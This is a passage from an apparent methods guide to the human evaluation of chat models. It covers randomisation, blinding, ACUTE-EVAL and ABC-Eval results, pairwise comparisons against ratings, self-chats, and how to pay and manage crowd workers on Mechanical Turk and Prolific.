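The simplest remedy is to hold every reply until the same minimum time has passed. Tan and colleagues did this on their server and then released the text at a constant speed. This doesn't help when a reply is already late, and they had to exclude 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% too long, about a fifth of those with otherwise usable data. Researchers who want to know which product people would prefer should keep the natural delays, because speed is part of what users get.

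Delay matters even more when researchers do not tell workers that their partner is a machine, because no person can type three sentences in half a second. *Beyond Words* (2025) cites studies in which chat programs seemed more human-like when they delayed their replies than when they answered almost instantly. Participants in those studies knew they were talking to a program, so the results do not show that a delay would fool anyone. A delay that grows with the length of the reply is at least closer to how people type.

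### Which model does each worker get?

The program should choose a model at random when the worker starts. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* found that scores depended heavily on the day of the evaluation, perhaps because different workers were online. When workers rated models individually, the researchers therefore ran all four at the same time. If they had tested the models on different days, a change in workers could have looked like a difference in quality.

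Assigning models purely at random can give one model many more conversations than another, especially in a small study. To prevent this, the program can assign models in blocks. With four models, each block of four workers gets every model once, in a shuffled order. A worker who talks to several models should also get them in random order, because the first can influence how the worker rates the rest. The study limited each worker to one conversation per model in these ratings, so that no worker had too much influence on the result.

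Workers can know they are talking to a program without knowing whether it is the laboratory's new model or the old one. To hide which model it is, the page should give every model the same name and appearance. When workers choose between two replies, the page should also shuffle the replies' positions, or a habit of clicking on the left will favour one model.

Researchers can also hide the models' identities from themselves. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, were surprised when a model called Lost in Conversation won a competition they had organized, because another team, Hugging Face, had done much better on the automatic measures. The organizers had two people score a random sample of the two models' conversations without knowing which model was which. Both agreed with the workers that Lost in Conversation was better,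 one by 2.78 to 2.47 and the other by 2.71 to 2.

The two people may still have learned to recognize the models. In 100 conversations, Hugging Face's model began 107 replies with a question word such as "what" or "who", while people did so 12 times. A common complaint in the blind comments was that this model asked too many questions. Such patterns remain in a transcript after the model's name is removed, and they should, because they are part of what the evaluation measures.

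### Human partners as a control

The same competition shows why it helps to include conversations between two people. Workers chatted with a partner for four to six turns each and then rated how much they had enjoyed it, from 1 to 4. The organizers collected 100 evaluations for each model and deliberately used a chat page similar to the one pairs of workers had used to produce the training conversations.

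Lost in Conversation won with a score of 3.11, followed by Hugging Face with 2.68, and the lowest finalist scored 1.6. Human partners scored 3.48, which is a more realistic benchmark than the maximum of 4. The winner's score was closer to the human score than to the runner-up's.

Across all its conversations, only 86% of the winner's replies were unique, compared with 99% for people. A worker who has one short chat cannot notice that the model says the same things to other workers, so the scores do not show that the winner was almost as good at conversation as a person. The human partners were also paid workers playing an assigned character, so their score is a benchmark for this task, not for conversation in general.

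### GuessWhich: a game with a human partner

*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) introduces GuessWhich, a game that measures how well a worker and a model perform a task together. A model named ALICE sees a secret image, and the worker asks it questions to find the image in a pool of similar ones.

Both start with a one-sentence description of the image, which another program wrote. The worker makes a first guess, then in each of nine rounds asks ALICE a question, reads the answer and guesses again. After the last round, the worker clicks on images one at a time until they find the secret one. The team's score is the number of clicks this takes, so lower is better.

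The researchers compared two versions of ALICE. One had learned to imitate people's answers to questions about images. The other had the same training, then practised with a questioning model, QBOT, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the pair for exchanges that helped QBOT identify a secret image. Earlier research had found that this practice made the two models much better at the task, moving the secret image from around 1,000th to around 500th place in QBOT's ranking of about 10,000 images.

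Each HIT consisted of ten games and paid $5, with bonuses of up to $3 for good guesses. Workers could take only one HIT, because people who get to know a model learn to predict its answers, and experienced players might have given one version an advantage. Of the workers who started, 76.7% finished, and the researchers discarded the games of those who didn't. They collected games until they had 28 complete sets for each version, or 560 games in all.

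Workers needed 6.86 guesses on average with the first version of ALICE and 7.19 with the version that had practised, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Workers also rated both versions on six qualities, including accuracy and fluency, and these ratings did not differ significantly either. The gains the researchers had measured between two models did not carry over to human partners.

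The researchers also had QBOT play with the same image pools:

| Questioner | Guesses with the original ALICE | Guesses with the ALICE that had practised |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Original QBOT | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| QBOT that had practised | 4.7 | 4.7 |

When both models had practised, the average fell from 5.6 to 4.7 guesses. The workers' results are precise enough to make a gain that large unlikely, but not to rule out a gain of a few tenths of a guess.

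The table also suggests why people saw no benefit. Replacing the original ALICE improved the score by only 0.3 with the original QBOT and not at all with the other QBOT. Most of the improvement came from QBOT, which after practice repeated its questions less often and asked more about what was visible in the image. In the human test, workers asked the questions, so they replaced the model that had improved most. The result is a good reason not to rely on scores from two models talking to each other, but it doesn't show that the practice was useless to people. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest testing the reverse, with QBOT asking the questions and a person answering.

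## What are workers asked to judge, and which form of question works best?

A game such as GuessWhich can be scored by the number of guesses, but ordinary chat has no built-in score, so researchers have to rely on workers' opinions. The form of the question can make the same two models look far apart or nearly equal, depending on what workers see and when they answer.

### One model or two, each reply or the whole conversation

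Researchers have to decide whether workers see one model at a time or two, and whether they judge each reply or the whole conversation. In the conversation about tomatoes, the model forgot that the plants were on a balcony. This is what a worker might do under each of the four combinations:

| | Each reply | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Mark six replies as good or bad, with "bad" for the question about the balcony | Give one rating at the end, perhaps 4 out of 5 |
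| Two models | Choose between two replies at every turn, such as the question about the balcony and one about the basil | Read this conversation next to another model's and choose the better speaker |

Rating one model at a time is simple, but people are less reliable at placing one thing on a scale than at saying which of two things is better. One worker's 4 may be another's 3, and the first model workers rate can influence how they rate the next. Researchers therefore cannot safely compare ratings from different studies, and usually have to have workers rate the old model again alongside the new one. Asking which of two models is better avoids the scale, but comparing every pair of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is six for four models and 28 for eight.

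Having workers judge each reply shows where a conversation went wrong. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that a score for the whole conversation can give too little weight to the few turns that decide whether a user is satisfied. But some faults, such as repetition, aren't visible in any single reply.

When workers choose between two models' replies at every turn, the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation and both models continue from it, so that both answer the same message. A model may then be following the other model's words instead of its own. If a model tends to repeat itself, the worker can keep rejecting the repetitions, and the conversation never becomes as repetitive as it would with that model alone.

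Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, avoided this by sending each message to two models and keeping each model's replies in a separate conversation. Workers saw both conversations side by side as they wrote. But if only one model asks a question, the worker's answer will make little sense in the other conversation.

### ACUTE-EVAL: comparing two finished conversations

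Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, developed a method for comparing whole conversations that workers have not taken part in. It has four steps:

1. Collect conversations between people and each of the two models.
2. Show a worker one conversation from each model, side by side. The models' messages are in colour and the human speakers' messages are in grey, so that the worker concentrates on the models.
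3. Ask one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The worker has to choose one of the two speakers, without the option of a tie, and is encouraged to give a short reason.
4. Repeat this with other pairs and other workers, count each model's wins, and apply a binomial test.

The binomial test starts from the assumption that the models are equally good, so that each judgement is like a coin toss. If one model wins w of N judgements, and w is more than half, the probability of a result at least this lopsided is

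p = 2 × [C(N, w) + C(N, w + 1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2ᴺ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgements out of N. With 100 judgements, 60 wins give p = 0.057 and 61 wins give p = 0.035. A model therefore needs 61 wins to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test also assumes that judgements are independent. Twenty conversations with each model make 400 different pairs, but one unusually good conversation would appear in 20 of them. Li and colleagues therefore showed each pair only once and, when they had enough conversations, each conversation only once. They found that more varied pairs made their results easier to repeat. They also limited each worker to a few pairs and dropped workers who failed a control comparison. As a check, they compared a model with itself, and workers split close to 50–50.

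This method lets researchers reuse old conversations. Li and colleagues compared seven models, several of them from earlier studies, without rerunning the older ones. The comparison is only fair if the people in both sets of conversations had similar instructions, since a dull human partner can make a model seem dull.

### Which words should the question use?

Li and colleagues also tested 13 wordings. They showed workers a conversation between two people next to one between a person and a weak model, and collected about 20 judgements for each wording. They then measured agreement as the share of workers who gave the more popular answer. For interestingness, it depended on the wording:

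| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| If one speaker is interesting and one is boring, which is the interesting one? (shortened) | 86.7% |
| Which speaker is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% |
| Who would you rather talk to for fun? | 70.8% |
| Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |

The wordings for how human a speaker sounded ranged from 71.4% to 76.9%, and those for how engaging the speaker was ranged from 82.5% to 87.5%. For interestingness, with 20 judgements, the best wording got about 17 workers and the worst about 14, a difference that could easily be chance.

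The larger weakness is that Li and colleagues used a single handpicked pair of conversations for each of their two chat tasks. Both weak models repeated themselves a lot, so the trials show which wording gets people to agree that a repetitive model is worse than a person. Another wording might be better for comparing two fluent models. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that high agreement doesn't prove workers understood the question as intended. Researchers choosing a wording this way should use several pairs, including some from models as close in quality as the ones they plan to compare.

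*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* used the preferred wordings for three qualities: whom the worker would rather talk to, who sounds more human and who is more interesting. When workers answered only one of these questions and chose between two replies at every turn, the win rates were similar for all three. When workers rated one model and saw all three questions together, they distinguished more clearly between the qualities, marking 70% of one model's replies as human-like but only 44% as interesting. Seeing the questions together may have reminded workers that the questions meant different things.

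The quality that researchers ask about can affect workers' answers much more than the exact wording of the question. Petrova and colleagues paid 23,404 people on Prolific to compare pairs from 28 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and choose a winner or a tie. People chose a tie 10% of the time when asked for the overall winner, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may not have tested their safety. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and someone asking about football scores has little reason to form an opinion on a model's ethics. Petrova and colleagues recommend conversations designed to test qualities like these.

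### Are comparisons more sensitive than ratings?

Li and colleagues compared their results with ratings from earlier papers on the same models. In PersonaChat, two speakers with assigned personas get to know each other. In Wizard of Wikipedia, they discuss a topic and one of them can look things up. The table shows how many pairs of models differed significantly with each method, counting only pairs with both kinds of result.

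| Task and question | Pairs | Significant with ratings | Significant with ACUTE-EVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engaging | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| PersonaChat, interesting | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, human | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, engaging | 9 | 5 | 3 |

ACUTE-EVAL did slightly better in three rows and worse in the last. The counts are also a rough measure, because the ratings came from other studies, each with its own number of workers. For one close pair, Li and colleagues estimated the hours of work each method would need. Comparisons reached significance and ratings did not, but this is only one pair.

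The last row includes Lost in Conversation and Hugging Face, the two leading models in the ConvAI2 competition. People who chatted with them rated Lost in Conversation 3.11 out of 4 and Hugging Face 2.68, a large difference. When other workers read conversations from the same competition side by side, they preferred Lost in Conversation only 54% of the time. People who take part in a conversation may notice things that readers miss, such as how tiring it is to answer one question after another.

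### Letting a model talk to itself

Even with ACUTE-EVAL, someone has to hold the conversations first. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this step by having workers compare self-chats, in which a model generates both sides of the conversation. For the engaging question on PersonaChat, all nine pairs in the last row of the table differed significantly with self-chats, and six of the seven models ranked in the same order as with human partners.

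The exception was the Hugging Face model. With human partners, it came fourth of the seven and won 55% of its comparisons against a simple baseline that picked from existing replies. When it talked to itself, its conversations quickly broke down, and it came last, winning only 26% of its comparisons against the same baseline.

The breakdown was a real fault, but people who chatted with the model rarely saw anything like it. A human partner can change the subject or ignore a strange remark, while a copy of the model may respond in the same strange way. A self-chat can therefore exaggerate a weakness that matters little to users. It could also hide a weakness, because the model is never tested with a partner who writes differently.

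Li and colleagues also worried that a strong model could score well by reciting conversations from its training data, but fewer than 1% of the exchanges in the best model's self-chats came directly from that data. The highest figure was about 10%, for a model that opened nearly every conversation with the same greeting. They recommend self-chats for early experiments, where a quick, cheap answer is useful and a researcher can read a few conversations to see whether they have collapsed.

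### Five methods on the same models

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* compares the different methods most directly. Its researchers, most of them at Facebook, used all four combinations from the first table and ran the whole-conversation comparison twice, once with human partners and once with self-chats. In every conversation except the self-chats, a worker and a model took six turns each.

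All the models were closely related. The main one was BlenderBot 3B, which had learned from Reddit discussions and then from conversations written for the purpose. It had to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in every reply. The researchers compared it with three others:

- the same model without the minimum length
- a much smaller model, with 90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion
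- a model of the same size that had learned only from Reddit

The table shows how often BlenderBot 3B won, in per cent.

| Opponent and question | Two models, each reply | Two models, whole chat | Two models, self-chat | One model, each reply | One model, whole chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length: preferred | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| No minimum length: human | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
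| No minimum length: interesting | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| Smaller model: preferred | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| Smaller model: human | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| Smaller model: interesting | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| Reddit only: preferred | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| Reddit only: human | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
| Reddit only: interesting | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

No method was the most sensitive in every comparison. Choosing between replies at every turn gave by far the highest win rates against the Reddit-only model, but was no better than chance for preference against the smaller model. Rating the whole conversation worked best against the smaller model and poorly in the length comparison. Self-chats always produced the same winner as chats with people, and the win rates differed by at most 12 percentage points.

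The researchers attribute this to the Reddit-only model's replies, which often made little sense. Someone taking part in the conversation notices such a reply at once, especially next to a sensible one, while someone reading two finished conversations may overlook it. The smaller model's weaknesses were subtler and may have become noticeable only over a whole conversation.

Some of the highest figures also depend on how the researchers counted. When workers chose between replies at every turn, the researchers ignored the first turn and counted whichever model won most of the other five as the winner of the conversation. This exaggerates a lead, because a model with an 82% chance of winning each turn would win most of the five 96% of the time if the turns were independent. After the first turn, BlenderBot 3B won 82% of individual choices against the Reddit-only model, but was counted as winning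 93% of conversations. Its win rate over all turns was 80%. That is still higher than the 70% from comparing whole conversations, but the difference is less than half the gap in the table.

The researchers also chose which turns to leave out after seeing which choice separated the models best. They had a reason to drop the first turn, which was mostly greetings. Workers preferred BlenderBot 3B to the smaller model on only 26% of first turns, probably because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often. But a new study should decide such rules in advance, or it may find a difference only because it tried several ways of counting.

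### How much work each method takes

For each question and each pair of models, workers spent an average of 5.73 hours choosing between replies and 6.03 hours comparing whole conversations. Rating one model on all three questions, both for each reply and for the whole conversation, took 4.39 hours. Comparing two models on all three questions therefore took about 17 hours with choices between replies and 9 hours with ratings. Comparing four models with each other would take about 103 hours with choices between replies and 18 hours with ratings.

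These hours reflect how much data the researchers collected, not the minimum needed for a clear result. They had an average of 324 judgements for each comparison of whole conversations, but only 68 final ratings for each model and question. When they estimated the time needed to reach statistical significance, the method whose win rates separated two models most clearly usually needed the fewest hours. Ratings are attractive for ranking many models, and comparisons are attractive when there are only two models and workers can easily see the difference side by side.

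### Longer replies, later turns and different days

BlenderBot 3B was compared with a version of the same model that had no minimum reply length. BlenderBot 3B won 73% to 85% of the time when workers saw the two models' replies or conversations side by side, but only 52% to 65% when they rated each model separately.

People seem to notice length mainly when they can compare it. This is a more likely explanation than ratings being less sensitive, since ratings of whole conversations were the most sensitive method for the smaller model. Workers who chose the longer replies often gave reasons containing words such as "information" and "detailed", while those who chose the shorter ones used "simple", "short" and "direct". The longer replies may have been better, but users normally talk to one model at a time, and separate ratings are closer to that experience. A large win in a side-by-side comparison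 may therefore overstate how much users would care.

The researchers also found that workers' marks for later replies predicted their final rating of the conversation better than their marks for earlier ones. Workers may have remembered the last replies best, but giving later turns more weight could also be reasonable, because there is less to judge in an exchange of greetings. Either way, a model that starts well and then gets worse will probably get a lower final rating than one that improves after a poor start, even if both write the same number of good replies.

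Ratings of single models also depended heavily on the day (see the previous section). To see how stable each method was, the researchers divided the results into blocks of 45 minutes' work. BlenderBot 3B's win rate varied between blocks with a standard deviation of 6 to 9 percentage points for comparisons of self-chats, and 14 to 16 for final ratings. Comparisons were more stable largely because workers can make more of them than ratings in 45 minutes, if the conversations already exist. Changes in the mix of workers also affect comparisons less, because a strict worker is strict with both models.

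### Labelling specific behaviours

A developer can't tell from a consistency rating of 3 out of 5 what went wrong. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces ABC-Eval, in which workers answer yes-or-no questions about every reply. The 16 questions include whether the reply contradicts something the model said earlier, misremembers something the user said, ignores the user's last message, gets a fact wrong or shows empathy.

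A model's score for each behaviour is the share of its replies that show it. In an example from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023), a model gets a fact wrong in the first of three replies and contradicts itself in the third. Workers label the replies 1, 0, 0 for incorrect facts and 0, 0, 1 for self-contradiction, so the model scores one third on both.

Finch and colleagues first divided the labels into three tasks of four to nine labels each, but people found this too much to keep in mind. They then used eight tasks of one to four related labels each. Among people with graduate-level education, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha. The final instructions also cover borderline cases. For example, if the user calls pizza the best food and the model answers "You're crazy", the reply does not count as antisocial, because it expresses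 disagreement rather than a real insult.

Workers had to complete three training conversations for each task. After each one, they saw their mistakes and an explanation. To qualify, they could get at most one or two replies wrong in the last conversation, depending on the task. Finch and colleagues offered the work to students, to Mechanical Turk workers and to workers the company Surge HQ had picked for their good record. Only the Surge workers finished a trial set of five conversations within two weeks. Too few students took part, and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. The Surge workers earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the others, so the difference may not be due to skill alone.

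For the main study, 46 students had 400 conversations of about 30 messages each with four chat models. Surge workers then judged the conversations using ABC-Eval, ratings from 1 to 5 for each reply or each conversation, and comparisons between pairs of conversations. The ratings and comparisons covered eight qualities, such as consistency and relevance.

Workers agreed more on most behaviour labels than on ratings or comparisons. As a group, the labels also better predicted how the students had judged their own conversations. Replies that went against common sense, lacked empathy or ignored the user were among the best predictors of a poor conversation, while showing knowledge made little difference.

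Finch and colleagues then counted the significant differences each method found among the six pairs of models, using 32 conversations per model or 32 comparisons per pair. The table gives each method's total across all the questions. The hours are estimates based on the median time per conversation or comparison.

| Method | Significant differences | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two conversations | 6 of 48 | 14 |
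| Rating whole conversations | 18 of 48 | 6 |
| Rating each reply | 26 of 48 | 43 |
| Labelling behaviours | 53 of 96 | 55 |

Comparisons came last, which seems to contradict ACUTE-EVAL. One reason is the small sample of 32 comparisons. Without ties, a model has to win 23 of them (72%) for a significant result, and when Li and colleagues asked about engaging conversation on PersonaChat, the highest win rate with human partners was 71%. Workers also compared much longer conversations on eight qualities at once and could choose "neither". But sample size doesn't explain everything, since ratings of whole conversations found three times as many differences in less than half the time. Each rating counts towards all three pairs that include the model, while a comparison counts towards only one.

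*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), a follow-up using the same conversations, found that ratings were also more stable than comparisons across different groups of judges.

The table probably makes the behaviour labels look better than they are. Some of them, such as changing the topic or mentioning a preference, describe a model's style rather than its quality. The test also compares shares of replies, and replies from the same conversation are not independent evidence. The main advantage of labels is that developers can act on them. For example, they showed that the four models went against common sense in about 15% to 20% of their replies and ignored the user in about 10%. But labelling the most useful behaviours takes about 15 minutes per conversation, while rating the whole conversation takes under three.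 Finch and colleagues recommend ratings for overall quality, and labels for finding particular strengths and weaknesses.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

Researchers can ask workers to rate and compare replies in the same task. In *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents*, Xie and Pu (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers read a short conversation and drag four models' replies into areas marked "good", "okay" and "bad", depending on whether they were emotionally appropriate. Workers could mark all four replies as bad, which they cannot do when asked only to pick the best one. Four workers judged each of 6,000 conversations. They judged only the next reply, though, so this method cannot show whether a model repeats itself.

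The company Cohere used a more detailed combination for its model in *Command A* (2025). People saw a prompt and two models' answers, rated each answer from 1 to 5 and could label common types of failure. They then said whether one answer was much better, slightly better or tied with the other. Cohere counted a tie as half a win:

Win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

If a tie counts as half a win, a model from Serban and colleagues that won 47.9% of comparisons and lost 11.7% would have a win rate of about 68%. Cohere found that counting "much better" and "slightly better" differently didn't change the ranking of models, but offering both options made people more confident in their answers.

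The two options can also help researchers decide which judgements to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first answered "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had answered "slightly better". The second figure is based on just 29 comparisons and is close to the 50% expected from random choice.

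### Do these findings hold for current models?

BlenderBot 3B and the models in the ABC-Eval study were far weaker than current ones, so their win rates and error rates are out of date. The clearest advantage of choosing between replies at every turn is also out of date, because it came from a model that often wrote nonsense. In the Prolific study by Petrova and colleagues, a language model rated 92.6% of conversations as having achieved their purpose. When both models do well, workers have less to base a choice on.

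In two recent studies, people often disagreed when comparing conversations. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people on Prolific compared each of 175 pairs of conversations. They agreed only 47.4% of the time when ties counted (kappa = 0.189) and 65.1% of the time without ties. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three people judged the same conversations using both yes-or-no labels and comparisons. On average, two of them agreed on 74.6% of the labels but only 57.6% of the comparisons. This fits the higher agreement that Finch and colleagues found for labels, although the three people in *AttuneBench* are too few to settle the matter.

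*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a current model. The researchers varied the prompt to make Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality. Lawyers then either scored a document against a list of criteria or chose the better of two. The order from the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the order from the scores. Comparisons also took less than half as long as scoring.

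These results may differ because the judges were comparing different kinds of things. Yang and colleagues had deliberately made some documents better than others, so each pair had an expected answer. Two people who disagree about which reply is more comforting may want different things. Comparisons seem to work well when most people would recognize the difference in quality, and less well when the choice is largely a matter of taste. However, Yang and colleagues had experienced lawyers compare legal documents, so their results may not apply to crowd workers judging conversations.

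Longer answers still tend to win comparisons. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes in which people chose a winner between answers of different lengths. Those models differed in many other ways, unlike the two versions of BlenderBot 3B, so the longer answers may also have been better. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges and found that wordy or assertive answers influenced them more when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately. This matches the pattern in the BlenderBot study, though people may not behave the same way as language models.

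There is also still good reason to judge more than one reply, since a test of the first reply alone would miss any later change in quality. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) found that the quality of a language model's replies fell sharply over a conversation, while replies written by people improved.

Behaviour labels need more data as models improve. If a model contradicts itself in 5% of its replies, 100 conversations with 15 replies each will contain about 75 examples. If the rate falls to 0.5%, they will contain seven or eight, too few to compare two good models reliably. Researchers then need many more conversations, or conversations designed to provoke the fault, such as long ones in which the worker returns to a topic from the beginning.

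None of these newer studies repeats the five-way comparison on current chat models, so it is unclear which method would now be most sensitive. A sensible starting point for comparing two similar models is to have each worker talk to both in random order, rate each conversation, and then say which model was better and by how much. If workers prefer the model with longer replies in the direct choice but don't rate it higher separately, the researcher should check whether length explains the difference.

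## How much should a task pay, and how large should it be?

Talking to two models, rating both and then choosing between them takes a worker far longer than picking the better of two sentences. The reward should reflect that time, and its size determines how many workers the laboratory can afford.

### From a reward to an hourly wage

Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so requesters had to work out the hourly wage themselves:

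hourly wage = 3,600 × reward / seconds per task

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues paid $0.02 for each choice between two machine-written sentences and estimated that a choice took 8 seconds. At that speed, a worker makes 450 choices an hour and earns $9.

This calculation counts only the time spent making choices. If the instructions take a minute to read, a worker who makes 20 choices earns $0.40 in 220 seconds, or $6.55 an hour, while one who makes only five earns $3.60 an hour. Any rejected work lowers the hourly rate further.

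In a live evaluation, workers also spend time waiting for replies. A reward of $1.75 for a seven-minute conversation comes to $15 an hour. If each of the model's ten replies takes eight seconds longer, the wage drops to $12.60 an hour. Workers who happen to get a slower model therefore earn less per hour for the same job.

Conversations take longer than the amount of typing suggests. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) paid $0.99 for a HIT of six conversations, each with at least ten messages from the worker. They report an average of about 6.7 minutes per conversation, or 40 minutes per HIT, so workers earned about $1.50 an hour. The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether the 6.7 minutes cover one conversation or all six, but hardly anyone could hold six such conversations and answer seven questions about each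 in under seven minutes. Workers who passed the quality checks wrote a median of only 63 words per conversation, so they must have spent most of the time reading, waiting, thinking and rating.

Requesters can allow for the extra work by adding a fixed amount to every reward. For a text-labelling task, *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) paid $0.17 per estimated minute plus a fixed $0.05, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. It aimed for $10 an hour, and later calculated that workers had earned about $14.

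### What workers actually earned

Most Mechanical Turk workers earned much less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser extension to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, or about $2 after allowing for tasks that overlapped. Only 4% earned more than the minimum wage.

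The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but some requesters posted huge numbers of badly paid tasks. Workers also lost time on HITs that they returned unfinished, which made up 13% of the HITs but 32% of the recorded hours. That share may be too high. Half of the returned HITs took less than half a minute but the average was over six minutes, so some workers had probably left a page open. The workers may also not have been typical, because they had volunteered to install the extension.

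When Huang and colleagues asked workers for the lowest rate they would accept, the median answer was $12 an hour and the average was $13.72. Huang and colleagues recommended paying about $15 in 2023. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a study that paid $25 an hour, or $6.25 for labelling 40 tweets, a job designed to take no more than 15 minutes. The study's researchers hoped this rate would give workers a living wage and reduce the pressure to hurry.

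The first estimate of how long a task takes may be wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) promised workers on Prolific $12 an hour and raised the payment when the task took longer than expected. *POQue* (2022) set the reward from times measured in pilots. Measuring the time is safer than asking workers, who overestimate it by 38%, according to a study that Huang and colleagues cite.

### Does higher pay buy better judgements?

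According to *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay made workers do more work but not better work. Workers who were paid more also named a higher amount as fair, and workers generally thought they deserved more than they got. Later results are mixed. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a paper on a toolkit for dialog studies, cites one study in which higher pay improved quality, another in which quality rose and then fell, and several in which it stayed the same. In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave workers an intelligence test and found that paying too much or too little affected their performance.

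One worker told Huang and colleagues that very high pay can backfire because people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them all. Limiting the number of tasks per worker removes much of the incentive to rush.

Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of the bonus made no difference by itself. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, their effort and the quality of their work rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. A laboratory that cuts its rates halfway through a study may therefore get worse judgements from returning workers.

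Clear instructions may improve accuracy more than extra pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people label images. Those given precise rules were 14% more accurate than those given vague standards. Adding a £3 accuracy bonus to the £4.50 base pay improved accuracy by only 3%.

The images had correct labels, so the researchers could reward accuracy. An opinion about a conversation usually has no correct answer, and a bonus for agreeing with others would encourage workers to guess the popular answer. It makes more sense to pay for reading and finishing the conversation, whatever opinion the worker gives.

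Fair pay can improve a study even if it doesn't make individual judgements better. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, 2023) cites earlier evidence that fewer people drop out when pay is higher. In live evaluation, dropouts can make a dull model look better than it is. Aksoy and Nevo (2025) found on Prolific that pay also influences who takes part, so changing the rate between two studies may change the sort of people who judge the models.

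### Fees and bonuses

Amazon charged requesters 20% of every reward and bonus, with a minimum of one cent per payment, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*. For HITs with ten or more assignments, it charged another 20% of the reward.

The minimum fee of one cent per assignment made very small HITs expensive. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues paid $100 in rewards for the 5,000 choices in each experiment. If each choice was a separate assignment, the minimum added $50 in fees. Grouping the choices into batches of 20, at $0.40 a batch, would have reduced the fees to $40, or to $20 with fewer than ten workers per batch.

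Requesters could also avoid the surcharge by splitting a HIT. The *Mechanical Turk Cost Calculator* recommended dividing a HIT with 12 assignments into two smaller ones. In the text-labelling study above, each HIT had 40 assignments and the average cost per text was $16.94, including a 40% fee. With smaller HITs and a 20% fee, it would have been $14.52. However, Mechanical Turk stopped a worker from doing the same HIT twice, but not from doing two copies of it, so a requester who split a HIT needed another way to keep the same person from answering again.

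Bonuses are useful for covering unpredictable costs, such as extra pay when a task runs long, but are less suitable as a replacement for basic pay. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 73% of workers said bonuses make them try harder, compared with 49% for higher normal pay, but some trusted only requesters with a good reputation to pay the bonuses.

### Why requesters should rarely reject work

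By default, work collected with ParlAI's crowdsourcing tools was approved automatically after seven days. Urbanek and colleagues point out that workers like to be paid quickly, but that some take advantage of a requester who approves everything immediately without checking it. A sensible compromise is to approve the work within a day or two, after checking that the conversation took place.

Requesters rarely rejected work on Mechanical Turk as a whole. They had rejected 0.6% of the HITs for which Hara and colleagues knew the outcome. But a few rejections could harm a worker far more than the loss of the reward. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who worked full-time on the platform and later organized workers, lists mass rejections among the problems they faced.

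Suppose a worker with 5,000 approved HITs and no rejections compares 100 pairs of conversations, each as a separate HIT. If the requester rejects them all, the worker's approval rate falls to 98%, too low for any HIT that requires 99%. The worker would need another 4,900 approvals to get back to 99%. If the same comparisons had been a single HIT, rejecting it would have left the rate above 99.9%.

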